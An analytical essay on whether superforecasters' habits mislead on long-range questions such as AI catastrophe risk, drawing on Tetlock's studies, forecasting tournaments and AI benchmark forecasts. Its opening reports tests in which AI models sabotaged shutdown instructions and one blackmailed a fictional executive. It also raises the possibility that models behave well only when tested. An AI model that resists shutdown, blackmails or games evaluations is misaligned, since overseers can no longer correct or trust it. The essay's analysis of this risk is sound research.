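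Researchers at Google DeepMind independently checked the shutdown result. They suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, and found that the behaviour disappeared in their tests when they made this clear. Palisade then reported that clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but didn't always eliminate it. These tests addressed one part of the argument, but nobody has been able to check the whole of it as Bethe checked whether the atmosphere could ignite, because there is no agreed theory from which to calculate the answer. Nor has anyone shown an AI system defeating a determined and organised human effort to stop it, and many sceptics base their case on that part of the argument.

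By these standards, AI takeover is better supported than nanomachines were in 1986 but much less well supported than the chain reaction was in April 1939. The closest match may be Szilard's position in the mid-1930s, when he had a coherent idea and some of the ingredients but lacked a piece that might not exist.

The same test should apply to the reassuring mechanisms. Many sceptics expect developers to notice bad behaviour and train it away, and this mechanism also has partial effects, since developers have reduced many faults this way. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would produce the same results, and nobody has shown that the method works on a system much more capable than the people checking it.

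Neither side has a measure like *k* for AI. The physicists of 1941 knew that they had reached 0.87 and needed 1, but nobody can say how far a model that blackmails a fictional executive is from one that could take over, or whether a threshold separates them.

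## Evidence from forecasts over five to twenty-five years

In the 1980s and 1990s, some people made forecasts over five, ten or 25 years, many of which have resolved. If tournament habits start to do harm as the horizon lengthens, these forecasts might show some sign of it. But most studies of them recorded only the probabilities people gave, not how they reached them.

### Theory-driven experts at five years

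Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the main exception. He collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and used a questionnaire about how they think to separate "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and expect exceptions. He also analysed some of the experts' explanations and found that better forecasters reasoned in more dialectically complex ways. Karvetski and colleagues later found the same pattern in tournament rationales.

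Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs. Accuracy fell fastest among hedgehogs forecasting about five years ahead in their own field. They had both a strong theory and plenty of knowledge to support it.

This result is evidence against inversion. The hedgehogs fell further behind as the horizon lengthened, but they should have caught up if distrust of big theories did harm over longer periods. However, five years is much less than the 74 years to 2100. The result also doesn't test the habit of starting from the status quo, because a hedgehog's favorite theory can just as easily predict that nothing will change.

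Experts' accuracy generally declined only a little over five years. It was never very far above chance, so it had little room to fall. Tetlock's often-quoted line is that the accuracy of experts' predictions "declined toward chance five years out", but Luke Muehlhauser looked up the figures for Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found a smaller drop than he had expected. Experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and 16 on long-term ones, which mostly meant three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%.

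Muehlhauser also reproduces an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate then as 125 days before closing. The chart doesn't show which habits gave them that advantage.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

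The longest test comes from a side project to *Expert Political Judgment*. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years.

In 1988, 13 people forecast which of 21 countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test. Four of them specialised in nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar list of questions, along with 40 about whether borders would change or regions would break away. Eleven of them specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

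The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who says 0% every time gets a score equal to the share of cases that changed. The base-rate column gives the scores of an imaginary forecaster who knew that share in advance and used it as the probability for every case.

| Topic and horizon | Always 0% | Correct base rate | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
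| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly better than the other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% in the cases where a country went on to declare and test a weapon, and 9% in the cases where it did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage.

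Errors grew by about 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year on borders, partly because more things change in 25 years than in five. People forecasting borders had about a third less error than the imaginary forecaster who knew the base rate at five years, but only about an eighth less at 25. The nuclear specialists still had about half as much error as that forecaster at 25 years.

Tetlock and his co-authors also fitted curves to these scores and extended them to longer horizons. In these projections, forecasters predicting border changes do no better than chance after a little over 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still do much better than chance after 100. Three horizons are a weak basis for projecting that far. But the contrast between the two topics fits Lifland's view that the subject of a question can matter more than how far off it is. The researchers suggest that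 the science behind building a bomb is much better defined than the causes of border changes. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on both engineering and politics, so it's hard to know which result applies to it.

Some distant questions may be more predictable than near ones. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that sports leagues try to keep their matches unpredictable, whereas someone who understood AI and economics extremely well might be able to say with near certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050.

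### What the 25-year forecasts suggest about habits

Tetlock and colleagues measured expertise, a few opinions about nuclear deterrence and world politics, and whether each person's forecasts were consistent across the three horizons. They did not score the forecasters' reasoning for use of comparison classes, complexity or any other feature, so the study provides only indirect evidence about the habits that win tournaments.

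Always predicting no change did worse over longer periods. On borders, it was 0.04 behind the forecasters at five years and 0.08 behind at 25. On nuclear weapons, it tied with the specialists at five years and was 0.07 behind at 25.

But the people who beat this rule also expected very little change, and 65% of the probabilities they gave were zero. They succeeded by starting from "no" and picking out the exceptions, which is how a sensible forecaster uses the status quo. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", then singled out India, Pakistan and North Korea, and put North Korea five to ten years away. It tested a weapon nine years later. The forecaster started from the general record, then relied on detailed knowledge of particular countries. The researchers chose this example because it was right, but they say the pattern of forecasts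 suggests that other specialists reasoned similarly.

People also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. If a country has a 20% chance of getting nuclear weapons in five years and the yearly risk stays the same, compounding gives a 67% chance over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher gave long-range forecasts lower than this calculation implies. Anyone who extends a short-run forecast of AI risk to 2100 in the same way will underestimate the long-run risk, assuming the yearly risk doesn't fall. Tetlock and his co-authors conclude that the nuclear specialists were more consistent as well as more accurate, but the difference in consistency wasn't statistically significant in their regression.

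However, forecasters sometimes expected too much change. Over 25 years, they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by six percentage points on average and underestimated border changes by three. Raising all long-range forecasts, or lowering them all, would therefore have improved accuracy on one topic and reduced it on the other.

### Slow topics and a war that didn't happen

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status in the period, so the specialists' advantage in spotting changes depends on a handful of people's judgments about these three countries. The main test compares 126 pairs of average scores, but many of those pairs concern the same country at different forecast horizons, so the test makes the result look more certain than it is.

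The choice of topics also favored the status quo. The researchers wanted questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance, so they used only topics where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Leaving out cases that were obviously not candidates for change, such as Iceland, made the task harder, but the rule still excluded any topic on which most cases changed. The researchers acknowledge that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasters who habitually expect little change should do well under those conditions.

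Forecasts of nuclear war show how much can depend on one event. In 1997, the same 34 people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no such attack by 2022, so the specialists did better for the first two periods, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' score became 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the specialists did worse. With a war between 2007 and 2022 instead, the scores were 0.40 and 0.37.

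This reversal doesn't show that the specialists reasoned badly, because whichever group gives an event the lower probability will usually score worse if it happens. Tetlock and his co-authors call the reversal a logical truth. But the specialists' better score in the real world is also weak evidence that they were right about nuclear war. If one person said 11% and another 18%, 25 years without a war multiplies the odds in favor of the first person's estimate by only 0.89/0.82, or about 1.09. By the same arithmetic, a long quiet period would do little to show whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of the risk from AI.

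The study also could not distinguish between small probabilities. People had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to write zero for anything closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who believed a risk was 3% and someone who believed it was one in a million would both have answered zero.

Tetlock and his co-authors ask whether the top forecasters were "niche-adapted" to fairly normal outcomes and therefore more likely to be caught out by extreme ones. Their data don't test this, but if it is true, forecasters might have to give up some short-run accuracy to do well over the long run.

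### Why older forecasts don't settle it

Muehlhauser hoped to learn from the many other old predictions. He found that very few studies were designed to show which factors made forecasts accurate. Forecasters had seldom given numerical probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. Many predictions were too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable".

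Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, but it had problems too. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast listed the antennas that would make up NASA's deep-space stations in 1985. The study marked this forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. The study also included forecasts that something would not happen by a given date, which don't predict a date of arrival at all. This scoring can't show whether starting from the status quo makes forecasts more accurate.

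### How longer questions can look easier

Public forecasting websites have more data, but little of it covers forecasts more than five years ahead. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record and score their own forecasts. Predictions more than five years ahead scored better than those less than a year ahead, with average Brier scores of 0.140 and 0.162 respectively.

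This doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict, because people ask different questions about it, and a change in the mix can hide a fall in accuracy on every kind of question. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Less than a year ahead | More than five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on easy questions | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Brier score on hard questions | 0.20 | 0.24 |
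| Share of questions that are hard | 80% | 20% |
| Average Brier score | 0.168 | 0.096 |

Dillon thought Simpson's paradox was a very plausible explanation for his result, and an earlier analysis of the same websites had found evidence of it. In this case, the paradox would mean that forecasters do worse on both easy and hard questions when the outcome is further away, but their average score improves because most of the distant questions are easy. On Metaculus, where moderators check the questions, he found the more usual pattern. The crowd's score worsened from 0.151 less than a year ahead to about 0.17 at longer horizons.

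Dillon found that fewer things happened than forecasters expected, and that the gap was wider for questions further ahead. The correction he estimated from half of the PredictionBook data would lower a 50% forecast to about 45% for questions less than a year ahead, but to 32% for those more than five years ahead. The status-quo habit of starting with "no" would therefore have helped these forecasters more on longer questions, which is the opposite of inversion. One likely reason is that people tend to ask about interesting possibilities, most of which don't happen. The correction is useless for small risks because, at the longest horizons, it turns any forecast below about 13% into a negative probability.

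Dillon had no rationales to study. He found that people who revised their forecasts were no more accurate overall, but three users had made half of all the revisions, so this is weak evidence about whether updating improves accuracy.

Larger datasets have the same gap. In October 2026, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Because these were collective forecasts, they can't show how individual forecasters reasoned.

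### AI forecasting systems

AI systems have recently become about as good as top human forecasters on short-run questions. A typical system is a language model inside a program that has it search for news, break the question into parts and combine several estimates. Researchers could use these systems to run tests of reasoning habits that would be impractical with people. They could give one system thousands of questions, tell it to start from a base rate in half of its attempts, and compare the scores with and without that instruction at each forecast horizon.

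They would still have to wait for long-range questions to resolve. Testing today's models on the 25 years after 1997 wouldn't replace that wait, because their training data covers what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a similar reason for distrusting several claims that AI had beaten superforecasters. Those claims came from tests on questions that had already resolved, where information about the answers can leak in.

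ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices. The horizons range from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The ten-year questions that superforecasters answered in 2024 won't resolve until 2034.

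In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

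Metaculus runs a contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Individual humans were still slightly ahead in summer 2026, when four of the ten professionals beat every system. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are now close.

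### What the comparison measures

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with answers that superforecasters gave once, in 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. The institute that runs ForecastBench has to estimate how those superforecasters would have done on newer questions, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

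Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy market prices. When researchers showed prices to GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that this problem also affects the human side of the comparison. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and none had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

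A market price combines many people's judgments, and a forecaster can do well by staying near it. No comparably reliable price exists for the long-run risk of human extinction.

When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders swung towards the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters at the company Good Judgment barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a good illustration of why small updates win tournaments, but the company chose the example itself, and the Federal Reserve's next decision was only days away. It doesn't show how the same forecasters would respond to an early sign of a process running out of control.

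The evidence now favors rough parity on short-term questions. Good Judgment's objections don't apply to the Metaculus contest in the same way, because its professionals answer fresh questions. But neither contest can show who is better over decades. The record of a system tested on questions that close within months, like a superforecaster's, doesn't show how well it forecasts over that span.

### What AI systems write about distant questions

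The AI systems' explanations of long-range forecasts show some of the habits people attribute to superforecasters. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It estimated a 7% chance, citing 50 years of failed vaccine research and listing several things that all had to go right, including drug trials, government approval and widespread use. A system from another company, Preseen, estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%.

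The three answers agree closely, but they aren't independent. Developers tune these systems to do well on the kinds of questions that made superforecasters famous, and Alexander suggests that anyone without access to one tell an ordinary chatbot to "think like a superforecaster". If superforecasters' reasoning habits mislead on distant questions, the systems may well have learned to make the same mistake.

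According to the same explanation, halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Whether AI will greatly speed up medical research by 2040 is one of the main uncertainties in the question. A forecast should include the chance that it does, but the summary doesn't show how much weight the system gave that possibility. A qualifier like this can bring a status-quo assumption into careful reasoning almost unnoticed.

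Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, which he cares about more. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He decided the question was unlike those the systems are good at, and kept his hopes for the treaty. He admits this is "a bad look" in an essay about people who refuse to trust AI forecasts. He may be right about the systems' limits, but he reached this conclusion only after seeing forecasts he disliked.

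Researchers could have AI systems answer thousands of questions that resolve in 2030, 2035 and 2040, and score the explanations for their use of comparison classes, dialectical complexity and assumptions that things will stay the same. As the questions resolved, they could check whether each feature's link with accuracy persisted, weakened or reversed. The forecast about colds cost $8, so 5,000 like it would cost about $40,000. This would give researchers the long-range forecasts with recorded reasoning that they now lack, although many of the answers would depend on the same few developments, such as how quickly AI advances.

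## The record of these habits on AI questions since 2022

Forecasts that have resolved since 2022 show that AI systems passed tests much sooner than most forecasters expected, and that superforecasters were further off than AI experts. But the same people expected too much of some other new technologies, and forecasts of AI's effects on business and public opinion were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

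### Four surprises about AI and two about green technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, including four on AI. Three concern the best score any system had reached on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

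The table shows how much probability each group had given in 2022 to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four, so the results aren't independent evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. If they count as a single result, the odds in favor of that view are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give it roughly 70 to 80%. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, would give odds of about 65 to 1, or a probability of more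 than 98%.

Comparing superforecasters with experts can't establish that the superforecasters' habits were to blame, because the experts also knew more about AI. Lifland's explanation that superforecasters lose their advantage on specialised subjects fits these four results as well as Sempere's explanation that they expect too little change. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to score the rationales that participants wrote in 2022 and compare people with similar knowledge of AI.

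Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

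Superforecasters expected less change than experts in all six cases, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Expecting slow change works for carbon capture but fails for AI benchmarks, plausibly because a benchmark record needs only one laboratory to succeed once. If ten laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of breaking a record this year, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The amount of carbon captured is a total across many plants, and somebody has to finance, build and run each one, so a single excellent plant adds little. A forecaster who reasons from how often individual projects disappoint will therefore be right about totals but will badly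 underestimate the chance of a new record.

In the dispute over extinction, people who worry about AI often argue that one sufficiently capable system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics point to the factories, mines and armies that such a system would have to control, which suggests that a catastrophe would depend more on many developments added together than on a single system.

### Two rules that beat the forecasters

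Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which probably put the group slightly ahead of the no-change rule but not ahead of the trend rule. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

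This is the best recent evidence for starting from the status quo. But the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule can win on such a set while failing badly on a few questions. For example, no AI system had won an olympiad gold medal as of 2022, so the no-change rule would have wrongly put the chance of one at zero.

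The trend rule did better, but forecasters who use it must choose which trend to extend. Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months will predict 12% two years later, while one who doubles the odds every six months will predict 40%. Benjamin Todd (2026), who sits on one of the institute's forecasting panels, blames a mistake of this sort for some of his own errors in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

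Todd's other mistake is closer to a tournament habit. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the new trend and the old one. Averaging like this is sensible when a run of unusual results may be partly luck, and superforecasters would probably recommend it. AI stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he stopped averaging the trends at the end of 2025.

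### Short-run accuracy and the risk by 2100

The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100, for AI or for any other source of catastrophe.

The more accurate participants did not tend to give lower estimates, which is awkward both for people who defend low estimates by pointing to tournament accuracy and for their critics. If skill on short-run questions carried over and the low estimates were right, accuracy should have gone with low estimates. The same should have happened if the habits that make people accurate over three years also made them complacent about 2100. Because the two theories disagree only about whether the accurate people would be right, even a strong correlation could not have decided between them.

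The data don't rule out a weak relationship between skill and beliefs about risk, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose, for illustration, that participants' scores correlated at 0.5 with their real skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as only 0.15. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so the institute could easily have missed it.

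The score also combines subjects, so a participant who correctly expected rapid progress in AI but wrongly expected cheap hydrogen would look average. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but luck would matter even more because there are few such questions and their outcomes were correlated.

More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute plans to use these questions to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views about existential risk.

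### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute set up a larger panel to forecast AI's progress and effects. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions, and new questions go out monthly.

The panel's forecasts of test scores have proved too low. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

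A reader's comment on that report suggests a less dramatic interpretation, though the forecast was still much too low. The section had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best score rose from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from 20% to 33%.

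In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that AI completes at least 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, so this error predates the current generation of models.

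Superforecasters have responded to these surprises more than experts have. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups.

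The superforecasters' larger updates don't fit the view that they cling to the status quo, though they had started lower and so had more to correct. Nobody yet knows whether 0.39 was enough. Still, by spring 2026 they expected some milestones slightly sooner than the experts did. Their median year for AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. For AGI, if it arrives before 2100, their median was 2047, compared with 2050.

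The AGI question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so forecasters are partly predicting how other panelists will vote. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out that the report had treated answers about the panel's future opinions as probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

Forecasters also underestimated AI's knowledge of biology. In a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had matched a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving in early 2025, although most of the experts had not expected this until 2030. The participants' estimates implied that AI with this ability would make a deadly epidemic two to five times as likely. The test result shows that they misjudged how soon the ability would arrive, but it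 cannot be used to check their more important forecast of how much the ability would raise the probability of an epidemic.

### One solution in 25 years

The panel's forecasts about mathematics are the clearest example of a base rate misleading people. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, the panel estimated when AI would solve or substantially help solve another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters gave similar answers.

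In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

Panelists who gave low probabilities often cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored it or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. If that rate held steady, the chance would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The panel's median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as these figures, as though AI would make no difference for five years.

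This is the closest the AI record comes to direct evidence about a feature of rationales, and it points towards inversion. But it covers only one question, and the researchers summarised the rationales instead of scoring each one. Ordinary tournaments must also include questions on which a base rate misled people, yet the use of comparison classes still predicted accuracy on average. The low forecasters could also have chosen other comparison classes. The high forecasters extrapolated from AI's olympiad medals and its rising scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, but the low forecasters tended to dismiss these as a different kind of challenge.

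Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, did considerably better than the panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains why he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He thought the usual base rate was too high, because the problems had been open for about a century on average before anyone offered a prize. On its own, a rate of one solution per century would imply only about 5% by 2030.

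Mayland's 40% also came from tournament habits, though not from the base rate. He was swayed by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland asked himself whether Hassabis was exaggerating and decided to take him fairly seriously. He also did a pre-mortem, in which he imagined having been wrong and tried to explain why, and it persuaded him that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

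Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because the Clay institute accepts a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication, so nothing published after 2025 could count by the end of 2027. He was right, and the question will resolve "no" for that date although AI solved the problem in 2026. The median expert's 10% was too high for the question as written, even though most people had badly underestimated AI's ability to do the mathematics.

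The score for 2030 may be just as misleading. If the Clay institute accepts an AI solution by then, Mayland's 40% will earn a Brier score of 0.36 and the median's 20% a score of 0.64, where lower is better. But the institute took seven years to recognise the solution to the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay would last into 2033, so the 2030 question would resolve as "no" and the median would score better than Mayland, with 0.04 against 0.16.

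Other forecasts avoided the two-year rule and still missed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. The median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered, and the question required AI to work independently and publish in a peer-reviewed journal. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), was about who would solve the next problem rather than when. In late 2025, the site's forecasters gave AI a 38% chance.

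AI researchers were the furthest from the truth. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this difficulty was about 2054. Todd, who reports the survey, himself gave a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. AI researchers aren't known for tournament habits, so those habits can't fully explain why people missed this.

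Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail, and says that forecasters have underestimated it every year. He adds that some experts don't agree that there is a problem. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and people remember the surprises. But selective memory can't easily explain why forecasters were too low on the olympiad, the benchmarks, the time horizon and the Millennium problem.

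### People who expected rapid progress

Forecasters who already believed in rapid progress were much better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a survey from the end of 2024, in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted what AI would achieve in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction.

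| Measure | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
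| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer than the no-change rule on the first six measures, but the no-change rule was much closer on public concern. These forecasters expected people to become alarmed about jobs and safety, and very few did. The no-change rule can therefore be accurate about the public's reaction to a technology in the same year that it fails on the technology itself.

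A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some who underestimated Cybench scores wrote about how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores. On revenue, many did extend a trend, multiplying by two or three. Revenue grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024, so their forecasts were far too low, though closer than if they had assumed no change.

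Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. As in the XPT, people's views about the long run didn't predict how well they forecast the short run.

Some people have written detailed scenarios instead of answering forecasting questions. Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw chatbots with mass appeal, heavy investment in apps built on language models, and programs that string many model calls together to do longer tasks. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival territories, which has happened far less than he described. He gave few probabilities, so nobody can score the scenario as they would a tournament forecast. It is also famous because so much of it came true, and nobody still reads or checks most other scenarios from 2021.

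His next scenario, "AI 2027", written with several colleagues in 2025, contains more numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, so a year's worth of predicted change took about 18 months. Todd puts the pace at 70 to 90% by the middle of 2026. Many readers had considered the scenario wildly aggressive, but although it predicted progress that was too fast, its error was smaller than that of most surveys, which predicted progress that was too slow. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the group's timelines have become slightly shorter.

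Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions, rating three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as unsettled. The wrong one, that freely downloadable models would fall away, was about companies and countries rather than what the technology could do.

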